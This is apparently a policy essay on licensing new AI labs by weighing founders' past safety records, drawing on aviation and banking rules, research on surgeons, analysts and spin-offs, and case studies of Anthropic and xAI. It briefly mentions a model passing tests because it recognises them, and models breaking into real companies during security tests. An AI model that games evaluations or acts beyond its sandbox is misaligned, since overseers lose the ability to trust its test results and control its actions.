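The approval limited Breeze to 22 large aircraft. ch-aviation's *Utah's Breeze Airways nears full certification* explains that the company would have to demonstrate its fitness again before exceeding that number. Breeze had arranged to lease 17 jets and had ordered 60 more from Airbus, with three due by the end of 2021 and roughly one a month after that. On that schedule, it would have had 22 aircraft in February 2022 and needed permission for the next one in March.

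Kulisch notes in *Aloha Air Cargo asks DOT to remove regulatory handcuffs on expansion* that the department usually sets such limits for a few years, either because it doubts that a new airline will stay solvent or to let it gain operating experience. Whichever reason applied to Breeze, its founder's decades of experience didn't exempt it. Limits can also outlast their purpose, as when Aloha asked the department to remove one after nearly 15 years.

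Breeze still couldn't fly in March 2021, because the FAA hadn't finished examining its systems. According to the FAA's *Completing the Certification Process*, the late stages of that examination include reviewing the airline's safety management system, checking that its aircraft conform to their approved design, and having it submit plans for a demonstration evacuation, a ditching exercise and a proving test. These steps are the same whoever founded the airline. ch-aviation's *US's Breeze Airways secures AOC, preps for launch* reports that certification ended on 14 May. Breeze wrote to the department that day asking it to bring the March certificate into effect.

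Breeze Airways already had a record of its own when it applied in 2025 to run scheduled international flights, but it still needed fresh approval and had to show that it could handle the new kind of flying. Aviation Week's *Breeze Nears International Launch After DOT Approval* points out that the airline applied almost exactly four years after its launch. Breeze said that its staff had worked towards certification as an international carrier for three years.

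Neeleman's record helped Breeze satisfy the test of its managers, but it didn't remove the fleet limit or replace any part of the FAA's examination. AI labs should probably be treated the same way. A strong founder should help a lab pass the part of the assessment that covers its people, but the lab should still have to show that its tests, security and release process work.

Examining people and systems separately can leave gaps if different offices do the two jobs. SkyWest Charter, an affiliate of a large regional airline, applied to the U.S. Department of Transportation to run frequent flights on 30-seat jets under lighter rules than scheduled airlines normally follow. In 2025 the pilots' union objected, accusing the department of leaving safety to the FAA when the law required the department to consider it too. The union for FAA inspectors added that the FAA lacked the staff and guidance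 to oversee such flights. In its *Final Order* (2025), the department said it had treated safety as its highest priority. It approved SkyWest Charter because the company met the FAA's current standards and no objector had shown that the company's own flights were unsafe.

The department was probably right to apply the rules as they stood, but the objectors correctly noticed that an office that judges managers can rely on the office that judges systems, which may itself be short of inspectors. This matters because ValuJet's experienced managers did not prevent the airline's 1996 crash, which killed 110 people. An AI licensing body should have one official who gives approval only after the examinations of managers and systems are both complete.

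### Directors and senior managers at banks

Bank regulators go further than the FAA in judging people as a group. The European Central Bank approves the directors of the euro area's largest banks. Under the 2021 edition of its guide to fit and proper assessments, it presumes that a chief executive has enough experience after ten years of recent practical work in banking or finance, much of it in senior management. It presumes the same of other executive directors after five years in management posts, and of ordinary non-executive directors after three. A candidate with less experience can still be approved if the appointing bank explains why they are suitable, and the central bank may require training.

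The guide also covers reputation, conflicts of interest and the time a director can give to the job. EU law limits directors of significant banks to one executive and two non-executive directorships, or to four non-executive ones, with some exceptions for posts in the same group. A founder's record is weaker evidence of a new lab's safety capability if the founder will work there only part-time.

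Collective suitability is the most useful of these criteria for AI. A bank has to show that its directors together have the knowledge it needs, and what a new director would add. Five excellent machine learning researchers might each pass an individual test yet be unable, as a board, to judge the company's security, and an examiner would catch this only by assessing them together.

Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, adds personal responsibility. A bank needs a regulator's approval to appoint a chief executive, chief risk officer or certain other senior managers. Each has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The statement also makes a manager's record easier to interpret later, because it establishes who was in charge of what. Much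 of the difficulty in attributing a source lab's decisions to individuals comes from the lack of such a document.

The British rules also deal with people who leave a bank quietly after misconduct. Before hiring someone for one of these posts, a financial firm must seek references covering the past six years. Regulated former employers have to reply on a standard form, which covers breaches of the regulators' conduct rules, findings that the person was unfit, and any disciplinary action that followed. They must disclose serious misconduct however long ago it happened. For six years after the person leaves, a former employer that discovers something that would have changed the reference generally has to send a correction. It also can't make an agreement with a departing employee that limits what it may disclose.

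### Posts for an AI lab

A licensing body could adapt these rules by requiring an AI lab to name the people in six posts. No regulator has tried the experience requirements proposed in this table.

| Post | Responsibility | Experience that should count | Experience that should count for little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Final decisions about training and release | Delayed or cancelled a valuable product over safety when they could have gone ahead | Raising money, or fame as a researcher |
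| Head of training | Starting, watching and stopping training runs | Ran large training runs and stopped at least one because the model behaved unexpectedly | Designing models that others trained |
| Head of safety testing | Tests for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour | Led the tests of at least two frontier models in the past three years | Safety papers with no involvement in a release |
| Head of security | Protecting the model from thieves and insiders; isolating test environments | Defended any organisation against skilled attackers | Passing routine compliance audits |
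| Head of incident response | Monitoring models in use and investigating accidents | Investigated serious accidents, in AI or another dangerous industry, and reported findings that embarrassed the employer | Public relations after an accident |
| Release inspector | Checking the safety evidence, with power to block a release | Refused to approve something under pressure, in any dangerous industry | Advising people who could ignore the advice |

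The release inspector is like an airline's chief inspector, who holds a separate post from the director of maintenance. The inspector should report to the board, not to the head of training. A lab with 20 staff may be unable to fill six full-time posts, so the licensing body could let one person hold two, as long as nobody inspects their own work.

Three years out of the last six would be too long a window for AI. Six years before December 2026, the leading language model was GPT-3, and nobody was running the kind of dangerous-capability tests that labs now run before a release. For safety testing, counting models also makes more sense than counting years, because one lab may release a model every two months and another only one a year.

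These thresholds would favour people from the few firms at the frontier, so the licensing body would need something like the FAA's exception for comparable experience. Someone who spent three years testing other companies' models at a government institute may know more about failed safeguards than a manager at one large lab. The head of security, the head of incident response and the release inspector would not need to have worked in AI, if they learn the lab's systems well enough.

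A bar on people with bad records should be narrow, as the FAA's is. If a source lab had a serious accident, the examiner should ask whether the person contributed to it. Barring everyone who worked there would punish those who objected and encourage staff at a troubled lab to leave early and say little.

### What to ask in an interview

The FAA's requirement that managers understand their own airline's manual suggests where to begin. An interview should be mainly about the new lab, because a founder can talk fluently about a former employer's procedures without having built any at the new one. These questions would be a reasonable start:

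- *For the chief executive and the release inspector, in separate rooms:* "Your last tests gave a worrying result, and a competitor will launch on Monday. Who decides what happens, and what if the two of you disagree?" If their answers differ, the power to stop a release probably exists only on paper.
- *For the head of safety testing:* "How could a dangerous model pass your tests?" A good answer would give a specific weakness, such as a model that behaves well because it recognises the test, and describe what the lab does about it.
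- *For the head of training:* "What would make you stop the current run tonight, and when did you last practise doing it?"
- *For the head of security:* "How do you know that a test environment is offline?" Anthropic's models broke into real companies because nobody had checked this well enough, so "our contractor set it up" is a poor answer.
- *For the head of incident response:* "If a model did something harmful in March, how would you find it in August?"
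- *For everyone:* "What did you get wrong at your last lab, what did you change afterwards, and what other work do you have now?"

Candidates will rehearse, and some will have been coached. The examiner can reduce the effect by changing the scenarios and comparing each answer with the lab's documents and with what colleagues said. Interviews are still better at exposing ignorance than at proving judgement, because someone who gives a perfect answer may simply be good at interviews. A chief executive who doesn't know who can block a release, for example, has clearly failed.

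### Whom to ask for a reference

A founder will mostly suggest friends as referees, so the examiner should choose others. The first should be someone who worked under the founder on safety, because subordinates see how a manager reacts to bad news. An outside evaluator who tested the source lab's models would know whether the founder gave testers enough time and access. A board member could say whether the founder brought problems to the board or hid them.

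The source lab should also have to provide a formal reference on the British model, which no AI lab is required to do now. The reference should state facts, such as which decisions the person was responsible for, whether they broke a safety or security policy, and whether an investigation was open when they left. Otherwise, a lab might damage a competitor with vague doubts, or praise a troublesome manager to get rid of them. The person should be able to see the reference and reply. This matters most when the lab says it dismissed someone for leaking and the person says they were raising a safety concern, because the same act could count for or against them.

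Some former colleagues can't speak freely. A confidentiality agreement forbids people to reveal private information, and a non-disparagement agreement forbids them to criticise the company, even when the criticism is true and reveals nothing secret. In the best-known example, Vox reported in May 2024 that departing OpenAI staff could lose equity they had already earned if they refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which also forbade signers to mention that it existed. Within days OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement term from its standard exit papers, said it wouldn't cancel anyone's vested equity, and released former employees from the obligation unless it was mutual.

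The exception for mutual agreements, in which the company also promises not to criticise the person, may be important here. Senior people who negotiate their departures are probably the most likely to have such an agreement, and they are also the most likely to found a new lab.

In July 2024 Anthropic said it wouldn't enforce past non-disparagement agreements against people who raised safety concerns about the company. California's SB 53 now bars frontier developers from using contracts to stop employees whose work concerns serious safety incidents from reporting a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the act, to the state's attorney general or federal authorities. But references are often about less serious matters, and a former colleague who wants to say that a founder habitually ignored testers may not be protected.

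These agreements bias references towards praise. Suppose ten people worked closely with a founder, and four of them would give a critical account. If agreements prevent three of those four from speaking, the examiner hears one critical account out of seven, so the critical share falls from 40 percent to 14 percent. The examiner should therefore ask every possible referee whether an agreement restricts them, and record how many decline to talk.

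A licensing body could fix part of this problem through its own rules. If it licensed the source labs too, it could forbid them to restrict what people tell its examiners, as British financial regulators do with references. It could also ask for the legal power to require testimony, since confidentiality agreements usually allow disclosure that the law compels. Until it had such powers, it would depend on waivers. The applicant can release its own former staff from their agreements, and a founder whose non-disparagement agreement is mutual can waive the source lab's promise not to criticise them. If a founder refuses, the examiner should ask why.

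## Checking whether safety performance moves with people

Interviews and references can establish what a founder did at the source lab. To give inherited credit, a licensing body must also assume that the founder will do as well in a different organisation. Researchers have tested that assumption on surgeons, stock analysts, financial advisers and several other groups. Nobody appears to have studied safety specialists who moved from one AI lab to another, so an examiner has to reason from these other professions.

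### Surgeons and stock analysts

Many heart surgeons operate at more than one hospital, so researchers can compare the same person's results in different organisations. Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, examined 38,577 bypass operations that 203 surgeons performed at 43 Pennsylvania hospitals in 1994 and 1995. About 3 percent of the patients died. Patients did better if their surgeon had recently done many operations at the same hospital, but the surgeon's recent operations at other hospitals made no significant difference.

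Suppose two surgeons each did 60 operations last quarter. The first did all 60 at hospital A, and the second did ten there and 50 across town. They have had equal practice, but the study implies that patients at hospital A are safer with the first. The blog Healthcare Economist (2009) quotes the study's tentative explanation that surgeons become familiar with a particular hospital's "assets", which presumably include its nurses and anaesthetists as well as its equipment.

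The finding concerns the benefit of a surgeon's recent practice, not talent or training, so it doesn't mean that a good surgeon becomes a bad one by changing hospitals. The paper concludes only that performance is "not fully portable". An effect that isn't statistically significant may also be real but small. The study is therefore evidence against giving a founder's record full credit at a new lab, but it doesn't justify ignoring that record.

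*Accumulating a Portfolio of Experience*, a later study of 71 heart and chest surgeons, is a little closer to the situation in AI because it covers the ten years after a breakthrough procedure came into use. Across more than 6,500 operations, experience with the procedure itself improved results more than experience with related work, but it was also more specific to the hospital where the surgeon gained it. If AI evaluators are similar, the experience an examiner would value most, such as running biological weapons tests on a frontier model, would also lose the most value when an evaluator moves to a new lab. General skill at designing tests would transfer better but help less.

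Research on stock analysts looks at people who changed employers. The magazine *Institutional Investor* publishes an annual ranking of the best analysts, based on investors' votes. *Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) found that ranked analysts who switched banks did worse immediately and for at least five years. An earlier version of the paper, by Groysberg and Nanda, says the data run from 1988 to 1996. *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004), in *Harvard Business Review*, reports a sample of 1,052 stars from 78 banks and an average fall in performance of about 20 percent.

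The decline was worst for analysts who went to a less capable bank and for those who went alone. Analysts who moved between equally capable banks recovered after two years. Those who moved to a more capable bank, or took colleagues with them, showed no significant decline.

Some stars probably owed their ranking partly to luck and would have slipped anyway. But the stars who moved with colleagues had presumably been just as lucky, and they didn't slip. The colleagues may not deserve all the credit, though, because a bank may hire a whole team only if the team already works unusually well.

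A new AI lab is usually the worse kind of destination because the source lab's test tools and data stay behind. Bringing colleagues should help, but only if they worked together. Five people from the same lab who never worked together are closer to five analysts who each moved alone. The examiner could ask who took part in the source lab's last three release decisions and how many of those people now work for the applicant. If only one of nine does, the applicant has hired one person without the routine that the group shared.

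### What spin-offs inherit from their parents

A founder has more influence over a company than an analyst has over a bank, so a founder might pass on more of what they learned. Several researchers have tested this on spin-offs, which are new companies that people start after leaving an existing company in the same industry. (In this research, the company they left is the "parent", even though it owns no part of the spin-off.)

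*Knowledge Transfer Through Inheritance* (Agarwal, Echambadi and colleagues, 2004) studied makers of computer disk drives from 1977 to 1997. Former employees of existing makers started 40 of the companies that entered the industry in that period. All of these founders had held senior posts, and 72 percent had worked in research engineering or production.

The study scored each company's technology from 0 to 1. A drive's score was the amount of data it stored per square inch, divided by the figure for the best drive of the same diameter on the market that year, and a company with several sizes of drive got the average of their scores. A spin-off's score over its lifetime was 0.15 higher for each extra point in its parent's score just before the spin-off began. If one parent scored 1 and another scored 0.5, their spin-offs' expected scores would therefore differ by only 0.075, about a third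 of the standard deviation among all the companies (0.23).

Spin-offs also scored 0.14 higher than start-ups with no ties to the industry, so having worked at any disk-drive maker made about twice as much difference as having worked at an excellent one rather than a mediocre one. The same may be true of frontier AI labs. If so, examiners should be wary of giving founders much extra credit for coming from the most admired one.

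The study found that spin-offs resembled their parents more closely in commercial habits. It counted a company as a market pioneer if it sold a new size of drive in the first year that anyone did. A third of the spin-offs from pioneers became pioneers themselves, compared with 6.8 percent of other spin-offs. A willingness to launch early seems to pass from parent to spin-off, which is a concern if the source lab tended to rush its models out.

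The spin-offs were more likely to survive than any other kind of newcomer, including ventures backed by an existing disk-drive maker. It is less clear that a better parent helped them survive. Klepper and Thompson (2009), in *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs*, point out that when Franco and Filson tested this directly on disk drives, the spin-offs of parents with better technology didn't last longer and, if anything, closed sooner.

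Phillips (2002), in *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances*, traced all 513 law partnerships that appeared in Silicon Valley's legal directories between 1946 and 1996. In 137 of them, at least one founder had worked at another local firm within the previous three years. During their first six years, these spin-offs failed at a yearly rate about 38 percent lower than firms whose founders were new to the area. (The model's coefficient is −0.48, and e^−0.48 is about 0.62.) After six years, the difference was no longer significant.

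The founder's rank at the old firm also mattered. Spin-offs started by name partners, those the old firm was named after, had less than half the failure rate of spin-offs started by junior lawyers. But this advantage was smaller when the old firm was large. By Phillips's coefficients, each doubling of the old firm's size went with a failure rate about 34 percent lower for spin-offs started by lower-ranked lawyers and about 18 percent higher for those started by name partners. Phillips's explanation is that senior people at a large firm are the most attached to its procedures, many of which don't suit a small one.

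This result is uncomfortable for AI because the founders with the most impressive records are mostly senior people from large labs. A research chief used to having 40 evaluators may design a release process that needs that many, then skip half the steps when only six are available. An examiner should ask what the founder has deliberately changed to suit a smaller company.

Founders from different firms may also hinder one another. Phillips found that spin-offs with more than one parent failed more than twice as often as those with one. This is only weak evidence, because just 19 firms had more than one parent and the result falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. But it is plausible, since founders from different labs may each assume that "the usual review" means the one used at their old lab.

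*Spawned with a silver spoon?* (Chatterji, 2009) also found that spin-offs outperformed other newcomers in medical devices, where a faulty product can kill. The advantage appears to have come mostly from the founders' knowledge of the market and the regulatory process, rather than from technical ideas they brought with them.

A licensing body can read this finding in two ways. Someone who has taken a heart valve through approval knows what evidence a regulator needs and may plan for it from the start, but they also know which questions regulators tend not to ask. A founder who has dealt with many regulators will probably submit a better application, and the examiner should not mistake this for a safer lab.

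These studies measured technology, survival and commercial success, not safety. Survival doesn't show that a firm is careful, since a law firm can stay open for decades while giving careless advice. Spin-off research supports the claim that founders carry over some useful knowledge from their old industry, but it provides much less evidence about whether they carry over caution.

### Why the founder left

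Klepper and Thompson argue that spin-offs happen because people disagree with their employer about strategy, can't win the argument, and leave.

They support this with short histories of leading spin-offs. In 1906, the head of sales and the chief engineer of Olds Motor Works, then a leading carmaker, left after its owners withdrew support for a car the two had proposed. The laser company Spectra Physics studied how to make one of its lasers much smaller but decided against it. A research manager who thought this was a mistake left to found Uniphase, whose small lasers made hand-held scanners possible.

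Their model describes the argument mathematically. A firm has to choose a strategy x, and the best possible strategy is θ, which nobody knows. The firm's value is

v = A − (x − θ)²

where A is what the firm would be worth with a perfect strategy. Each manager forms a best guess, m, about θ. From that manager's point of view, the firm loses (m − x)² by following its own plan instead of the manager's. If starting a company costs k, the manager leaves as soon as (m − x)² reaches k.

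For example, let x be the number of weeks a lab spends testing each model, and suppose the lab has settled on eight. Let k be 25 in the same arbitrary units. The head of safety favours 14 weeks, so the gap is 6. Its square is 36, which is more than k, so the head of safety leaves. The head of product favours two weeks, which is also a gap of 6, and leaves too. A third manager, who favours 11 weeks, has a squared gap of only 9 and stays.

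The founders of the two new labs can both truthfully say that they left over a disagreement about safety testing. An examiner who recorded only that reason would miss that the first founder's departure is evidence of caution and the second's is evidence of the opposite.

The change may also have happened at the parent. Thompson and Chen (2011), in *Disagreements, employee spinoffs and the choice of technology*, observe that many founders started spin-offs to keep using an old approach that the parent was abandoning. Someone may leave a lab to keep testing for 14 weeks when the lab cuts testing to eight, or to keep testing for two weeks when the lab raises it to eight.

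The theory also gives no reason to think that the person who left was right. Managers who share all their evidence should end up agreeing, so Klepper and Thompson explain lasting disagreement by assuming that one manager has better information than the others realise. In their model, the person who leaves does know more. But they acknowledge that other models, including an earlier one of their own, produce the same departures from managers who are overconfident. An examiner can't tell from the resignation alone whether a founder was better informed or overconfident.

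The evidence for the theory has a similar weakness, because the histories rely partly on what the founders said later. Klepper (2007), in *Disagreements, spinoffs, and the evolution of Detroit*, tested the theory on every company that entered the American car industry between 1895 and 1966. The data cover where each company came from, where it was based and how long it made cars, so they can show whether spin-offs appeared and survived as the theory predicts, but not what the founders and their employers had argued about.

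Some departures have little to do with strategy. Charles Sporck left Fairchild Semiconductor for National Semiconductor partly because his stock options were small, and the American president of one laser company left in a pay dispute after the company was sold. Spin-offs were also more common around a takeover or a change of chief executive. If a founder resigned a month after a takeover, the examiner should check whether the safety disagreement began before the takeover.

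The best way to check a founder's stated reason for leaving is to compare it with what they did before and after. Dated memos may show what they argued for at the source lab, and the new lab's first testing schedule shows whether they meant it. If a founder says they left because eight weeks of testing was too short, but then plans six weeks at the new lab, the stated reason deserves no credit. The public evidence on why the founders of particular AI labs left is uneven.

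### Whether bad records follow people

In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru assembled the records of all registered financial advisers in the United States from 2005 to 2015. About 7 percent had a record of misconduct, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 percent of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year. The firms that hired them tended to have worse records than other firms.

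A record may look clean only because someone has removed the bad entries. In *Deleting Misconduct* (2021), Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob studied brokers who had persuaded arbitrators to remove complaints from the public register. These brokers were still about three times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct.

Misconduct also spreads to colleagues. *Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2018) studied mergers between advisory firms, which gave advisers new colleagues they hadn't chosen. It compared branches of the same merged firm, so the merger itself couldn't explain the result. Advisers became about 37 percent more likely to commit misconduct if their new colleagues had a history of it. This is a reason to look beyond the founders, because in a lab of 20 people, one senior engineer used to faking test results could influence everyone else.

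Police officers show a similar pattern. In *The Wandering Officer* (2020), Ben Grunwald and John Rappaport followed 98,000 full-time officers at almost 500 Florida agencies over 30 years. In an average year, just under 1,100 working officers, or about 3 percent, had previously been fired from a police job. These officers were more likely to be fired from their next job than either new recruits or experienced officers who had never been fired. They were also more likely to receive a complaint for what Florida calls a "moral character violation".

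Supervisors may watch a previously dismissed officer more closely and so find more to complain about, which would exaggerate the effect. But agencies presumably rehire the least worrying of the officers who apply, which would understate it. The study can't fully separate these possibilities, but closer supervision seems unlikely to explain the whole effect.

A whole company can also try to escape its safety record. Some American trucking firms with bad safety histories close down and register again under another name, and regulators call them chameleon carriers. In *Motor Carrier Safety*, the US Government Accountability Office (2012) searched for new applicants that shared details such as an owner or address with an older company and had a reason to hide the connection. It found 1,136 in 2010, up from 759 in 2005. Among such applicants from 2005 to 2010, 18 percent had a severe crash, meaning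 one that killed or injured someone, compared with 6 percent of other new applicants.

These are percentages of companies and don't adjust for miles driven. A chameleon carrier already has trucks and customers, so it may drive more in its first year than a real start-up, which could explain part of the gap. Matching details also don't prove evasion, since a son may honestly take over his father's yard and phone number. Even so, a threefold difference is large, and at the time the regulator checked for disguised applicants only among passenger carriers and household movers, which made up about 2 percent of new applicants in 2010.

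An AI lab's owners could try the same thing after an accident. A licensing body should therefore check whether an applicant, whatever its name and date of incorporation, has the same engineers, code and computing contracts as a lab that recently closed. If it does, the examiner should treat the closed lab's record as the applicant's own. Aviation rules address a related problem by restricting people who contributed to the loss of an operator's certificate, but these restrictions depend on someone noticing the connection.

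Phillips provides the only evidence here on founders from a failing organisation. Spin-offs founded within three years after their parent collapsed failed at about double the rate of other spin-offs. He suggests that the founders took poor routines with them. They may also have had fewer clients to take. Phillips did rule out another explanation, that the founders' departure had damaged both firms at once, because the spin-offs should then have failed mostly while young, and they didn't.

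### Whether bad records deserve more weight

The studies of advisers and surgeons measured different things, so they can't settle whether bad records deserve more weight than good ones. Misconduct multiplied an adviser's risk by five, whereas a surgeon's experience at one hospital brought no detectable benefit at the next. These results appear to favour weighing bad records more heavily, but a fair comparison has to use the same outcome for both kinds of record.

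If 7 percent of advisers have a bad record and offend at five times the average rate, the other 93 percent must offend at about 0.7 times the average, because 0.07 × 5 + 0.93 × 0.7 ≈ 1. A bad record therefore multiplies an adviser's estimated risk by five, while a clean one reduces it by only about 30 percent.

This happens because almost everyone has a clean record, including most of the people who will offend later. A bad record is informative because it is unusual, so an unusual good record can be just as informative. Few senior staff at AI labs have risked their jobs to stop a profitable launch, so a founder who can prove that they did should get substantial credit.

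Law firms provide a second, more balanced comparison. Spin-offs in general did much better than other new firms, but a failed parent roughly doubled a spin-off's failure rate. Together, Phillips's two estimates suggest that a failed parent cancelled the spin-off's inherited advantage, so that it did about as well as a firm whose founders had no local experience. This calculation is rough because the estimates come from different models.

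The difference may come from the kind of bad record. The studies of advisers and police officers are mostly about dishonesty and abuse, which people can commit by themselves anywhere. Good performance at a hospital or an AI lab depends on colleagues and tools that stay behind when someone leaves, and poor performance often does too. If an evaluator missed a dangerous ability because the source lab gave the testing team too few chips, the same evaluator might do well at a lab that gave them enough.

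An examiner should therefore separate misconduct, such as hiding a test result or lying to a board, from failure, such as missing a fault or badly configuring a test environment. The evidence supports treating misconduct as a serious warning about the person wherever they go. A failure is probably no more likely than a success to be repeated at a new lab, unless most of the group moved together, as with the chameleon carriers. In that case, the causes of the failure may have moved too.

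Even misconduct doesn't justify barring people automatically. Roughly 0.6 percent of advisers commit known misconduct in a given year. Previous offenders do so at five times that rate, or about 3 percent, which leaves 97 percent with nothing new on their record that year. That risk might be acceptable for a supervised junior post at a lab. But the licensing body should refuse to let a previous offender decide whether to release a frontier model unless there is strong evidence of change, since one more lie could be catastrophic.

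Being too harsh is also dangerous. If any blemish could end a career, people would have more reason to hide accidents, and labs would have more reason to let staff resign quietly. A licensing body could reduce this risk by treating an accident that someone promptly reported much more leniently than one that others discovered. The right size for each adjustment depends on how much weight the body gives to inherited records.

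### How closely these trades resemble an AI lab

| Field | What the researchers measured | What is similar at an AI lab | What is different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart surgery | Deaths of patients | Specialists rely on a team and its equipment | Deaths were frequent enough to count; an AI catastrophe would be rare |
| Stock analysis | Investors' votes | Well-known individuals change employers, sometimes with colleagues | Votes partly reward fame |
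| Disk drives | Storage density and survival | Senior engineers leave to compete in a fast-moving industry | Density is much easier to measure than safety |
| Law firms | Closure | The firm consists mainly of its people | A closure seldom harms the public |
| Financial advice | Recorded misconduct | Breaking the rules can be profitable | One adviser can act alone; a model release involves many people |
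| Policing | Dismissals and complaints | A new employer may not know why someone left | Officers have far more individual contact with the public |
| Trucking | Severe crashes | A company can reappear under a new name | The same trucks and drivers often carry on |

The most important similarity is dependence on a team. The performance of both surgeons and analysts was less portable than their reputations suggested, and researchers in both fields traced this to the organisation around them. Work at a frontier lab depends on the organisation at least as much as work at a hospital does. It would be surprising if the performance of AI safety specialists were more portable than that of surgeons, because surgeons at least find a similar operating theatre wherever they go.

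The comparison with surgery is weakest on the pace of change. A bypass operation changed little between 1994 and 1995, but a test that was adequate for one AI model may be useless for the next. This could make old experience less valuable than it is in surgery, but it could also make old routines less valuable, so people would lose less by leaving them behind. Nobody knows whether the loss in the value of experience or of routines is larger.

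A licensing body could eventually collect better evidence by recording what each applicant's founders had done before, then planting faults in the labs' test systems and seeing which labs caught them. But there would be few labs to compare. Suppose eight of ten labs whose founders had strong safety records caught the fault, while only five of ten labs without such founders did. A gap at least that large, in either direction, would arise by chance about 35 percent of the time. The body would need to repeat the exercise many times, with different faults, before it could say whether the founders' records had predicted anything.

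## What labs founded by people from other labs have done

Several AI labs were founded by people from other labs, and their conduct is the closest thing to a direct test of whether founders bring safety capability with them. Anthropic, xAI, Mistral and Character.AI are the most useful to compare because nearly all their founders came from the same few companies.

### Anthropic

Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research and, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, had helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3 after working at Google Brain. He had also co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early paper on how AI systems could cause accidents. A licensing body would have found evidence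 that he could make models more capable and had thought about the dangers.

Amodei has given several reasons for leaving OpenAI. NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Dario Amodei Explains Why He Left Sam Altman's OpenAI* gives differences over vision as the main cause and lists his belief in scaling (making models more capable by making them bigger) among the key reasons. The Decoder reports that he had lost trust in the sincerity of OpenAI's leaders, and that technical disagreements weren't the cause. He again cited a lack of trust and a different vision in a June 2026 interview, which Business Today (2026) connects to concerns about safety and governance.

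These accounts can all be true, but only some concern safety, so an examiner in 2021 could not have judged from the stated reasons alone how careful Anthropic would be.

Anthropic's early conduct was more informative. *Time* reported in 2024 that the company had a working chatbot in the summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT, and held it back partly for fear of starting a race. The story comes from the company, but it probably gave up a large commercial lead by waiting. In September 2023 it published one of the first safety frameworks. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute judged its current framework the most detailed among those of the nine companies they graded, and credited the company with defining risk tiers and naming an officer responsible for following the framework. Anthropic is also the only one of the nine that publishes both its models' standing instructions and a specification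 of how the models should behave.

Its record since then is mixed, as the weakened pause pledge and the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests show. The Institute's reviewers also criticised it for having no independent audit of its safety evaluations. Several described both Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards self-improving AI.

### xAI

Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023. He had been an original board member of OpenAI, which he left in 2018, and an early investor in DeepMind, according to Pastis (2023), in *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’* DIGIT's *Elon Musk Launches New Artificial Intelligence Startup, xAI* reports a founding team of 12. They had worked at DeepMind, OpenAI, Google Research, Microsoft Research and Tesla, and some had contributed to GPT-4. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, advised the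 team.

Musk's stated reasons for founding xAI included safety. Engadget (2023) reports that he wanted a "third option" to OpenAI and Google, and a truth-seeking AI that "hopefully does more good than harm". He had warned about the dangers of AI for years, and xAI had an experienced team and a well-known safety adviser. Anyone judging the lab by the records of its people would have seemed to have strong grounds for crediting it with safety capability.

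An incident in February 2025 suggests that few of the founders' old routines had reached xAI. Someone had instructed the company's chatbot, Grok, to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. In *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, Nolan (2025) reports that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed a former OpenAI employee who hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". Babuschkin thought the system had worked, because xAI publishes Grok's instructions and users had spotted the change, but one employee had still been able to alter a public product without approval.

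xAI released its Grok 4 model that July without a safety report, as reported by Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. According to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the company had committed in its own framework to share evaluation results. Its draft framework had also set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits on cyberattack skills, and the final version, which xAI published in August, left the limits out. The paper doesn't establish why, but an examiner would want to ask who made that decision.

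The most visible harm came after xAI let all Grok users generate and edit pictures in December 2025. By January, people were using it to make fake sexualised images of real women and, researchers warned, of children. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans, and Virginia and Oregon sued in November 2026 (AsiaOne, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images made with AI*, 2026). Virginia alleges that xAI, now SpaceX Super Intelligence, removed standard safeguards to attract users, and that users could still make such images through a separate app and website after the company announced restrictions. The company says that it tests and adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics, and that it reports offenders to the police.

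Some former employees describe the problem as deliberate. One told The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever" and said that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder. Another, Devin Kim, alleges in a lawsuit that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). These are accusations, some from people who left on bad terms. The missing safety report is easier to verify, and it wasn't the last. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had argued that xAI may have broken California law by releasing Grok 4.5 without the transparency report that SB 53 requires.

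It is hard to say how much of this record belongs to the original team. Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led research and safety, left in February 2026, by which time half of the 12 founders had gone (Fortune, 2026). By the end of March everyone except Musk had reportedly left (The Next Web, *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company*, 2026). Musk posted that month that the company "was not built right first time around" (quoted in Bloomberg, *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs*, 2026). But most of the founders were still there when xAI launched Grok 4 and the image tools, so either they didn't object or their objections had little effect. If Musk made the final decisions, his colleagues' experience at careful labs could not have protected the public unless one of them had the power to overrule him.

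### Mistral

Arthur Mensch of DeepMind and two Meta researchers, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. They said they wanted to build a European competitor to the American labs and release models that anyone could download and modify. They didn't present the company as a response to carelessness at their old employers.

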